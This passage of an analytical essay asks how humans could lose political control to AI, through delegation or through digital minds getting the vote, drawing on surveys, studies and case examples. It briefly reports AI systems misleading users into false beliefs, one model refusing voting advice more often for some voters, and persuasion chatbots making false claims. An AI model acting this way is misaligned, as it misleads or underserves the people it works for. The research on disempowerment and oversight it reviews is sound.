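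The Census Bureau's series on firms' AI use has already broken twice. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". About 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. By February 2026, when the bureau was asking about any business function, about 30 percent did, and by October about 40 percent. The rise from 30 to 40 percent is real growth, but nobody can tell how much of the jump from 12 to 30 percent was growth and how much came from the broader question.

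Then, in October 2026, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire to comply with an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms that said they didn't know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while the share that said yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. No one has shown that the new name caused these changes. Tracking delegation over twenty years will still require questions whose wording governments don't change.

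Other surveys give very different figures. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census Bureau's estimate that 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, about 41 percent of whom used generative AI for work. Part of the gap arises because firms that use AI are larger on average. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, the share of firms using AI rises from 18 to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

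Firms can also use AI without letting it make decisions. On a poster about the same research, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 66 percent of the firms that use AI do so only to help people with their tasks. Most use it in no more than three business functions, and 71 percent of the firms that have replaced any tasks with AI have replaced only a small number. Only about 10 percent of the businesses the bureau contacted replied, so these figures are less reliable than one might expect from a sample of 117,000 firms.

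For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Someone was actively using AI at 69 percent of their firms, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. If that forecast is right, human workers won't lose much bargaining power before 2029, but AI may surprise executives as it has surprised others.

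### Who decides

A few sources come closer to measuring delegation itself. Deloitte, a consultancy, surveyed 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries (IO+, *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt*, 2026). Forty percent said their organisation let AI make decisions or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent. At 23 percent of the organisations, it was unclear who was responsible when an AI system did harm. The first figure could include anything from a chatbot that refunds a late parcel to a system that picks investments. The second is more worrying, because an organisation that doesn't know who is responsible for a decision probably doesn't know who could reverse it.

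Companies that sell AI can see how their customers use it. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that, in an earlier Anthropic study, nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that between April and November 2026 the average business user's weekly requests rose 1.4 times, while requests to its most advanced models rose 3.5 times. Businesses are evidently giving AI harder work. But a request for a second opinion on a merger and an instruction to carry it out each count as one request, so these data don't show who makes the decision.

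Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). If a ministry delegated its work that fast, it could go from its first AI-led project to having AI lead a quarter of its work between one budget and the next.

The 26 percent figure is a poor measure of lost control. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Claude led it under human supervision. None of the work counted as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). The figure doesn't show who chose the research topics, or whether Anthropic's researchers could still do the work without Claude. Anthropic's staff also know more about AI than almost anyone, and the system they are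 delegating to is their company's main product, so a tax office would probably delegate more slowly.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since studied the same company. It had access to internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to using AI in research. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that autonomous work could soon matter more.

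Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more of the report on trust than usual. The review still suggests that an organisation can depend heavily on AI for its speed while people continue to direct the work. Anthropic's researchers could presumably stop using Claude tomorrow, but they would fall behind their rivals.

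### One and a half million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used conversations with Claude to study what happens when one person asks an AI system what to think or do, which surveys of firms can't show. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who had both worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers used AI models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, so as to protect users' privacy. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The ratings covered three ways a conversation could disempower the user: she might come away with false beliefs, let the AI make her moral judgments, or let it take actions that ought to reflect her own values.

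The third kind could easily be political. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants to protect a forest from developers but has no time to write to the authorities, so an AI drafts her public comment. If the comment doesn't express what she thinks, her action no longer matches her values, even though she understands the facts and knows what she wants.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 cases of the most common kind at that rate.

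Moderate and severe cases together made up roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about society and culture or health, but less than 1 percent of those about software development, the largest category. So the rate was highest on the subjects where people most need their own judgment.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual disempowerment as well as the risk of it. They found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. "It wasn't me" was a typical complaint. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

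Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The rise might reflect changes in Claude, in who left ratings, or in how much users were willing to confide. People who rate conversations also aren't typical users.

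Users also rated the conversations with a moderate or severe risk higher than average. Conversations in which someone had come to believe something false also scored above average, while those in which someone regretted an action scored well below it. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor warning sign, at least for harms that people don't notice.

The study covers one company's product in one week, and Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ a lot between AI systems. Their method also leaves a lot of room for error. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but the scale has only four steps, so a rating of "moderate" counts as within one step of "severe". The first filter also wrongly discarded about one in ten relevant conversations.

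The study's main limitation for the question of political control is that it examines single conversations, so it can't show whether a ministry, a court or a whole electorate has become dependent on AI. Sharma and colleagues don't count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need those skills to understand the world or act on their values, just as forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't harm someone with GPS. By that standard, an official in Carrow who can no longer write a budget but agrees with every line of the software's draft hasn't been disempowered, even though Carrow couldn't take the budget back if enough officials were like her.

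### Warning signs

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. They want statisticians to measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI systems. They would also monitor AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power turns into political power. They don't say in detail who should collect this data or how much warning it would give.

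The signs of electoral displacement would be fairly easy to collect:

| Sign | Who could collect it | How early it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| More people believe that AI systems have experiences, or support giving them the vote | Polling companies | Years before a franchise law |
| Courts or parliaments give digital minds other rights, such as owning property | Legal researchers | Probably years before the vote, if the vote follows at all |
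| The number of digital minds in the country grows quickly | Data-centre operators and tax offices | Before a franchise law, if officials can agree what counts as one mind |
| Digital voters outnumber the winning margin at the last election | Electoral officials or journalists | Just over six months after the law in the faster example, with a 51 to 49 split |
| The number of digital voters keeps doubling | Electoral officials | Within a year of the law, and more than two years before a majority in the faster example |
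| Most digital voters favour the same party | Polling companies | Before their first election, if they answer honestly |

Two counts of the electoral register are enough for a first estimate of the doubling time. If the number of digital voters rose from 1 million to 1.41 million in three months, it would double in six months at that rate. One quarter's growth could be misleading, because many existing digital minds might register as soon as the law allowed it. After three or four quarters, the trend would be clear.

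Delegation leaves less tidy records. The first seven signs in this table come from Kulveit and colleagues, and the last two show whether people could still take the work back from AI.

| Sign | Who could collect it | How early it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income rises | National statistics offices | Late, after much of the work has moved |
| AI systems mainly make more of the major decisions in companies | Auditors or regulators | Early, if firms report honestly |
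| AI systems spend more money without supervision | Banks and payment companies | Early |
| AI produces more of what people read and watch | Media researchers | Early |
| Laws become more complex | Parliamentary libraries | Early, but laws also grow for other reasons |
| AI takes a larger role in courts, policy-making and security forces | Audit offices and parliamentary committees | While the handover is under way |
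| Democratic mechanisms have less effect on what happens | Political scientists | Late, perhaps after several changes of government |
| Officials miss errors that inspectors have planted in AI drafts | Audit offices | Before officials lose the skill to judge the drafts |
| A department can't do its job with its AI systems switched off | Audit offices | Late, but possibly while people who know the work are still available |

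Most of these indicators could rise for harmless reasons. For example, AI's share of national income would grow if machines made everyone richer while people kept making all the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues list as open research questions how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the points of no return might be.

The obvious measure of review, how often officials change or reject what the software proposes, has the same problem. If a ministry's officials rejected 20 percent of drafts one year and 2 percent five years later, the drafts might have improved, or the officials might have stopped reading them. An inspector could find out which by planting errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in a pension formula, in a hundred draft regulations and counting how many officials noticed. Airports already do something similar by inserting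 images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether baggage screeners are paying attention.

Switching the software off for a week would be a tougher and more expensive test. A ministry has little reason to run either test, since a bad result would embarrass its minister and a good one would save no money. An audit office that answers to parliament would be a better choice to run them, provided its inspectors weren't using the same AI systems to look for the errors.

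## Whether elections expose the transfer or hide it

Everyone hears the result of an election, whereas an audit office has to look for delegation. If AI systems took power by winning votes, people would at least know that it had happened, and when. But an election can also reassure people who ought to worry. If they see orderly queues, an honest count and a peaceful handover, they may believe that they still govern themselves, or that they freely agreed to give up power.

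### What an election makes public

A proposal to give digital minds the vote would probably start a public argument. In 1959 Swiss men voted on whether women could vote in national elections, and about two thirds said no. In 1971 about two thirds said yes. Both times, each side knew the question, the date and roughly how many people it had to persuade. Opponents of votes for digital minds would have the same advantage, but opponents of delegation often wouldn't, because they may hear about a ministry's new software only after officials have started using it.

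If the law passed, the electoral register could show how many digital voters there were. In Britain, anyone can inspect the full register under supervision, and political parties receive copies. A party that wanted digital votes would also have to promise digital voters something in its manifesto, such as a lower tax on computing, and human voters could read that promise too.

A count doesn't show who voted for whom, though. If a party won 56 percent of the vote in a country where 56 percent of voters were digital, its supporters could be a mixture of humans and digital citizens, but many people would assume that they were all digital. In a sample of German polling districts, ballot papers already carry a code for the voter's sex and age group, so statisticians can work out how young women or old men voted without identifying anyone. A similar code for digital voters would show whether most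 humans had opposed the winning party.

The evidence might still arrive late, because a fast-growing digital electorate could look harmless at one election and decide the next. Observers would know from the vote count that humans had lost the election, but not whether humans had already lost their influence over the ministries.

### When a valid result looks like consent

If Carrow's humans complained about their new digital government, it could truthfully reply that human members of parliament passed the franchise law, that human citizens took part in the election, and that officials counted their votes correctly. But people can accept a count and obey the winner without agreeing that digital minds should govern permanently.

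Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the outcome as legitimate. Adam Przeworski popularised one explanation, that losers comply partly because they expect a fair chance of winning later. Human voters would lose that reason to comply if the digital population kept doubling and voted mostly against them. Electoral displacement might therefore be hard to present as consensual once humans realised that their loss was permanent, though many might not realise this at the first election they lost.

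Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, combined 1.24 million survey responses on how satisfied people were with the way democracy worked in their country. The responses came from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. Dawson counted people as winners if they had backed a party that joined the government. Winners were more satisfied than losers throughout, and the gap almost doubled over the three decades, mainly because losers became less satisfied.

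Dissatisfied losers may still accept the rules. *Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* compares winners and losers in 36 elections and finds no significant difference in their support for norms such as accepting defeat. This support held up fairly well even in highly polarized countries. But *Losers’ dissent* (2025) finds that defeat lowers satisfaction more among populist voters, who tend to treat the result as a sign of whether democracy works at all. If a human party lost to digital voters, some of its supporters would probably accept the result while others called it a fraud.

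All of these voters lost to other humans, and most could hope to win next time. The research shows that people often put up with losing, but not how they would react to losing permanently to AI voters.

It may be more relevant to delegation. In the version of Carrow where only humans vote, the winning party's supporters are presumably about as satisfied as winners elsewhere, and the other side has its turn after the next election. Nobody loses permanently, so no large group has an obvious reason to complain, even if ministers of both parties sign nearly the same budget.

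Dawson's research also suggests a possible test. Winners are happier than losers partly because they expect policies they like and partly because people enjoy beating their opponents. If software had made elections irrelevant to policy, and voters had noticed, the first reason should weaken and the gap between winners and losers should shrink. Instead, the gap has grown. Dawson attributes much of the growth to weaker democratic institutions, such as courts and legislatures that no longer restrain the government, which would leave losers with more to fear. This is modest evidence that up to 2024 people still thought it mattered a lot who won. It is only modest because voters could go on believing this long after it had stopped being true.

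### How people judge a government that uses AI

A valid election could hide delegation only if citizens also accepted how the elected government makes its decisions. Early experiments gave some reason to doubt this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment that Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published in 2020. People read that the European Union's spending would be decided by politicians, by an AI system, or by politicians choosing among an AI system's suggestions. They considered decisions by the AI system alone the least legitimate. When politicians kept the final choice, people thought the process was about as fair as one without AI, but felt citizens had less say in it.

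That result gives some reason to doubt that the public will notice delegation. People accepted an arrangement in which software proposes and a minister chooses, but the minister's choice could become a formality if the minister stopped reading the proposals. The participants were also judging a hypothetical system in 2019, years before most of them had used a chatbot.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested more directly whether what people know about delegation matters. They showed each of 1,201 people in the United Kingdom three short descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare payments and bail decisions. For each task, some people read that human officials did the work. Others read that AI did it and brought benefits. The rest read about the same benefits plus one problem: the state could become unable to manage without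 AI, people might have no good way to challenge a decision, or nobody could see how the AI had reached it.

When people read only about the benefits, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. They also felt slightly more strongly that the country was losing control of important decisions. Once the description mentioned a problem, trust fell below its level in the human version, and the sense of lost control rose sharply:

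| What people read | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits, but the state may come to depend on it | 5.43 |
| AI does it, with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI does it, with benefits, but nobody can see how it decides | 5.43 |

About 45 percent of people who read about human officials scored above the midpoint of this scale, compared with 82 percent of those who read about dependence on AI. Whichever problem people read about, between 66 and 71 percent wanted the state to use less AI.

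Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI, services improve, and trust rises, which encourages the government to introduce more. By the time people understand the drawbacks, the change may be hard to reverse. The experiment supports the first half of this sequence and suggests how people might react at the end, but it can't show that events would happen in that order. Participants answered minutes after reading a paragraph, and real voters would also hear from ministers who disputed what it said.

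The experiment also shows how a human-only election could expose delegation. An opposition party could put the paragraph about dependence in its leaflets. If voters reacted as the participants did, the party would have a popular issue, and the government would have to explain how much its software decided. A party would be less keen to raise the subject if it had used the same software to write its manifesto or expected to need it in office.

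Other research shows that AI can help people accept decisions they oppose. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI interviewer spent about 45 minutes asking people about their lives and their views on work-related policies. A second tool placed the interviewees on a chart by how strongly an AI model predicted each would support a proposal, such as a 30-dollar minimum wage. Users had to open the profiles of three people with different views, and could hear them describe their experiences in their own voices, before seeing the group's decision.

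In a randomized experiment with 181 people, every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate, and they trusted and understood other participants more. They weren't consistently more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them, partly because the chart sometimes made the group's divisions more noticeable.

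Fulay and colleagues want to help people live with fair decisions they dislike, and hearing a stranger explain why she needs a higher wage is a good reason to think better of her side. But the chart made decisions seem more legitimate to participants without giving them what they wanted. A government whose decisions came from software could use a similar display to make citizens feel heard, whether or not what they said affected the outcome. The study is small and covers one tool, so it shows that this might work, but not how well it would work on a whole country.

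Sahoo (2026) goes much further in the preprint *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, arguing that a decision by an AI system with a known objective looks more impartial than one by a human official, most convincingly in subjects too complex for humans to check. The system would therefore be "maximally trusted precisely when trust is most dangerous". If this were right, elections would hide delegation best where it had gone furthest.

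Sahoo offers no data on trust to support this. The preprint's only dataset covers US federal spending, which Sahoo uses to argue that government agencies lose expertise when emergencies take money away from preventing problems. Sahoo puts spending on prevention at 150 billion dollars in 2007 and describes this as about 86 percent of all federal spending, but total federal spending that year was well over 2 trillion dollars. The percentage makes more sense as a share of the two categories that Sahoo compares, prevention and emergencies. The preprint's mathematical model doesn't support the claim either, because its main equation never lets human capacity grow, which guarantees the result that lost capacity doesn't come back.

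Contrary to Sahoo's claim, experiments suggest that people trust AI in government less when they know that oversight is weak. Wuttke and colleagues' participants trusted the government less after learning that nobody could see how its AI decided, and participants in the German experiment considered AI acting alone the least legitimate option. A weaker version of Sahoo's claim could still be true. People might trust a system that nobody oversees if they see only its benefits, as participants did when they read only about better services. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also reports research in which trust passed between political leaders, local government and the AI systems that governments use. A popular new government that keeps its predecessor's software after an election might therefore make that software more popular.

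### Advice and persuasion

AI can also affect an election before anyone votes. A voter who asks a chatbot which party suits her is seeking advice, and she still has to decide whether to take it. Persuasion is an attempt to change her mind, whether or not she asked for help. If she lets the chatbot fill in her ballot, she has delegated the choice. In all three cases, her name would appear on the register and her ballot would be counted as one ordinary human vote.

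*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) examines AI voting advice during Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. The prime minister had called the election at short notice, leaving voters little time to compare eleven parties. Miyazaki and Hall invented voters who differed in sex, region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most also held a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues, from nuclear power to married couples' surnames, while some expressed none. The researchers then asked five AI models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to search the web and choose a party for each voter.

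Each model received 1,100 questions a day, one for each combination of two sexes, two types of area, eleven regions and 25 versions of the voter's opinion. Four models answered for seven days and the fifth for five, for a total of 36,300 observations.

A voter's opinions changed the chance of a particular recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic details. That is roughly what a voter would want from an adviser. Surprisingly, all five models disproportionately recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although two smaller parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, took similar positions on many issues. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model. Four more advanced models showed the same pattern in March.

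When a voter gave no opinion, three of the five models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party at high rates, so the models didn't favour the left in general. Miyazaki and Hall think the recommendations depended on which sources the models could access. Major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, while the Communist Party runs an open website with its own daily newspaper, which the models often classified as independent journalism.

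This explanation is plausible and fits the links that several models gave. It is harder to confirm for Google's model, which included links in only 0.1 percent of its answers. The experiment involved no real voters, so it doesn't show that anyone voted Communist because of a chatbot. Each invented voter sent a single message, but a real person might argue with the answer or ask about other parties.

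Refusing to answer had political effects too. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini declined to choose a party in 20 percent of cases overall, but in 38 percent when the voter held a right-leaning view on foreign workers. Voters with that view would have received less help than others, and no one could have detected this from the election result.

Suppose that 5 percent of Carrow's ten million voters ask a chatbot how to vote, about the share reported in Britain, and that one in ten of those changes party because of the answer. That is 50,000 votes, as many as the digital citizens who could vote when Carrow's franchise law took effect in the other story. Journalists could count the digital citizens on the register, but they would find it much harder to identify the humans who had followed a chatbot's advice, especially since some would have forgotten why they changed their minds.

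The changes would hardly matter if they cancelled out. The Japanese result is worrying because models from three competing companies made the same unexpected recommendation, so a voter who checked one against another could have become more confident in it. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), predicts that political parties may also learn to write for AI readers. A chatbot designed to give neutral advice would then pass on material that a party had written to influence its answers.

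Chatbots can also persuade voters when instructed to. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate by around 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were false, and the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

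People in that study had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which many voters would refuse to do. Chatbots that don't take sides may have much less effect. Velez, Green and Sevi state their finding in the title of another 2025 paper, *Chatbot Voting Advice Applications Inform but Seldom Sway Young Unaligned Voters*.

AI can change voters' minds without taking control from them. People have long learned from newspapers and been persuaded by friends, and a voter who hears a good argument from a chatbot may understand the election better. Persuasion would threaten human control if a few systems moved many voters in the same direction and those voters couldn't find out who had chosen that direction or hear opposing arguments.

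### AI proxies and absent voters

An AI Frontiers article describes how advice could gradually turn into delegation. An assistant starts by suggesting which candidates deserve its owner's donations or votes. As it learns more about her, it consults her only on questions whose answers it can't confidently predict from her past behaviour. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, because nobody would have to read them all. Finally, she could let it vote on her behalf. The article suggests that something like this may happen first in companies, where AI proxies could cast investment funds' shareholder votes.

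*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes direct democracy through AI agents, much like the legislature of proxies imagined in AI Frontiers. Each citizen would decide how much freedom to give her agent and could take over at any time.

Such a system could give people more influence than they have now. A citizen who currently chooses between two parties every four years could have a say on school meals, water pipes and bail, and could cast her own vote on the subjects she knows best.

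AI Frontiers warns that a proxy might misunderstand its owner, favour the company that made it, or be hacked. It also questions whether people have finished political opinions for software to discover. People form opinions by arguing with one another, so citizens who left the arguing to their proxies might come to believe whatever the proxies told them they thought. This would be hard to detect by asking people whether their proxies had voted correctly, since by then they would agree.

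Lavi worries about populism, because people may answer carelessly when they don't have to carry out the decision themselves, and suggests constitutional limits on what the agents could decide. She also sees a paradox in that only powerful leaders could set up the system, but it would take away their power, and people who work hard to win power seldom want to give it up.

Her answer on privacy is less convincing. She argues that people already share their political views online, and that secret ballots might matter less if power were widely distributed. But secrecy also prevents vote-buying, since a buyer can't check how the seller voted. A proxy that stored its owner's opinions and votes would hold the proof a buyer wanted. The same record would let an official easily audit a proxy by comparing what a citizen had told it with how it voted. A country would have to give up some secrecy to get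 that check.

Small errors by proxies could decide a close election if they all favored the same party. Suppose voters prefer party A to party B by 51 percent to 49, and proxies get 5 percent of votes wrong. If they are equally likely to misjudge either party's supporters, party A still wins with 50.9 percent. If all the mistakes are about party A's supporters, it gets 46 percent and loses, even though the proxies' overall accuracy is the same. A few companies would probably supply most of the proxies, so errors in one direction are a realistic danger, and the Japanese experiment shows what they could look like.

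AI could also vote for people who don't turn up. *Generative AI voting* (2026) tests this idea by using AI models to imitate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and comparing their choices with those of humans. The AI voters were fairly consistent on simple ballots and much less so on ballots that let them express more complicated preferences. Results were fairer under proportional methods such as equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part of a budget and funds a project when its supporters can jointly pay for it. Under such methods, AI representatives could help restore a fair result when many people stayed at home.

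The study's results are encouraging for elections in which people divide up a budget, because a mistake about one voter may change only the funding of a playground. They are a weaker guide to a national election with one winner. People who don't vote may also be hard to imitate, because they leave less evidence of what they want, and some stay away on purpose.

Suppose 6.5 million of Carrow's voters go to the polls and AI representatives vote on behalf of the other 3.5 million. The humans who vote choose party A by 52 percent to 48, a lead of 260,000. The AI representatives choose party B by 54 percent to 46, a lead of 280,000, so party B wins by 20,000 votes. The official turnout is 100 percent, which looks like a democratic success. The public can see that AI decided the election, and argue about whether it represented absent voters correctly, only if officials publish the two counts separately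 instead of just the total.

### A minister nobody elected

A government can also give an AI a title without an election. In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government as a minister responsible for public procurement, the awarding of state contracts to private firms. Since January, Diella had been an assistant on a government website, helping citizens obtain official documents. Rama said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella, which appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress, addressed parliament by video later in September, and opposition members protested.

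Albanians voted in May, four months before the government announced Diella, its virtual minister, so they had no chance to vote on the appointment. But voters don't usually choose individual human ministers either. Diella's powers matter more than the lack of a vote. President Bajram Begaj's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with an elected human. Opponents argued that the constitution didn't allow software to hold the office.

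Diella still had the title of minister at the end of 2025, but it is unclear how many contracts, if any, it had awarded without a human official. By then, prosecutors investigating rigged tenders had obtained house arrest for the director of the state agency that built it. The allegations concerned people at the agency and didn't show that Diella had made a corrupt decision, but they illustrate why an AI minister can't be more trustworthy than whoever controls its software and data.

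Newspapers around the world reported that Albania had made an AI system a minister, which is far more attention than most procurement software gets. But readers could learn very little from the title about who chose the winning bids. A ministry that let ordinary software rank every bid, and always followed the ranking, might have delegated more than Albania did without anyone reporting it.

### What voters could learn from the result

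Whether an election would reveal that humans were losing control depends on how they were losing it. If AI systems had joined the electorate and officials recorded which voters were digital, the register would show how many there were, and a sample of ballots coded by voter type could show how they had voted. People could then see the transfer of power as it happened, although they could still mistake one defeat for an ordinary swing of opinion.

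If only humans voted but AI shaped their choices, observers could learn almost nothing about that influence from the result alone. Researchers would have to question the main chatbots every day, as Miyazaki and Hall did in the last week of Japan's campaign, and find out how many voters had followed the answers. A survey would underestimate that number if people didn't realise that a chatbot had influenced them. If AI proxies voted for their owners, officials could publish what share of the ballots the owners had read before they were cast. The vote would be mostly human if owners had read 90 percent of the ballots, but close to an election among AI systems if they had read 2 percent.

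If the transfer of power came after the vote, when elected ministers followed their software, the new government's decisions would be better evidence of it than the election. Similar budgets before and after wouldn't prove much, because laws and old promises fix most public spending in advance. A better test would be a promise that clearly separated the two parties and that a minister had the power to keep. Suppose Carrow's new finance minister had promised to reopen 40 rural hospitals, and her software recommended against it. If she reopened them and the ministry found the money, the election would have changed policy. But if she read out the software's reasons for keeping them closed, as her predecessor had, voters would learn more about who was making the decision from her speech than from the election result.

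## Where each route can be stopped or reversed

Carrow's voters might learn from their minister's speech that software had decided the fate of the rural hospitals. Their options would depend on how far the change had gone. On the electoral route, people can step in when developers design digital minds, when those minds gain legal status, when parliament decides who may vote, and when officials count the ballots. Delegation has no such sequence, because thousands of offices hand over work at different times, so its remedies have to be general policies.

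### Which minds companies build

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't expect artificial persons to emerge from future models unless developers aim for them through deliberate choices about architecture and training. If so, a few AI companies could close the electoral route by not making those choices, and a government would have only a few firms to regulate. If a wish for independence arose by accident, companies would have to look for it and train it out. Uploads are harder to control through design because a faithful scan copies the person's wish for freedom, so a government would have to ban the technology.

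The ban would harm people who wanted a digital friend or hoped to outlive their bodies, and the harm to someone who is dying would be very great. A legislature could lift the ban later. Undoing a decision to allow such minds would be much harder, because once they existed and objected to deletion, many people would call deleting them murder. Developers also can't recall a model that others have already downloaded.

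If other countries didn't ban digital minds, Carrow could still keep foreign ones from voting by refusing them citizenship.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some US states have already acted on the legal status of AI. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious, or include related provisions. Smith, Caviola and Alexander documented these bills in a May 2026 report and summarised it in *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. The early bills were mostly a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and other natural things. Sponsors of the newer ones cite religion, child safety and the fear that companies will blame their software for harm.

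| Text | Status by September 2026 | Would it stop AI votes? | Would it limit delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Indirectly, by denying personhood | No |
| Tennessee law | Enacted in April 2026 | Indirectly, by denying personhood | No |
| Oklahoma bill | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, but not enacted | Indirectly, by denying personhood | No |
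| Ohio and Missouri bills | Not enacted | Indirectly, by denying personhood | Slightly, by keeping AI out of corporate office |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Published in March 2026, with no legal force | Indirectly, by opposing personhood | Yes, but only as a general principle |

Citizenship rules already keep AI systems off the electoral register, and these laws add a second barrier. They mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise recognise an AI system as a person. Tennessee's law passed the two chambers by 93 votes to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The law excludes algorithms, software programs, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". Read literally, it would also exclude an uploaded voter, since an emulation is a software program.

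A later legislature could remove the barrier by repealing the law with an ordinary majority, even in the same act that gave AI the vote. Federal courts could also override a state law by deciding that the US Constitution protects digital minds as persons.

Besides personhood, Tennessee's sponsors were worried about attempts to run AI systems for public office and the appointment of robots as chief executives, both cited in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But the law doesn't stop a human politician from promising to obey a chatbot, or a human executive from doing whatever a chatbot recommends.

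A Missouri bill would have gone further by barring AI from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). A company could have complied by giving the title to a human who signed whatever the software produced.

Smith, Caviola and Alexander object mainly that legislators are deciding too early. Experts disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, and a statute can't settle the question. The three also doubt that the bills would achieve what the sponsors want. A child won't become less attached to a chatbot because the law calls it a non-person, and courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. The three take no firm position on personhood, because legal status might make advanced AI systems behave better or help them gather resources and power.

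In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost proposes that such laws expire after a fixed period, for example ten years, unless legislators renew them. None of the bills he examined has an expiry clause. He also worries that officials will stop studying a question that the law treats as closed. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using money to promote gun control. The law didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the AI bills don't restrict research funding.

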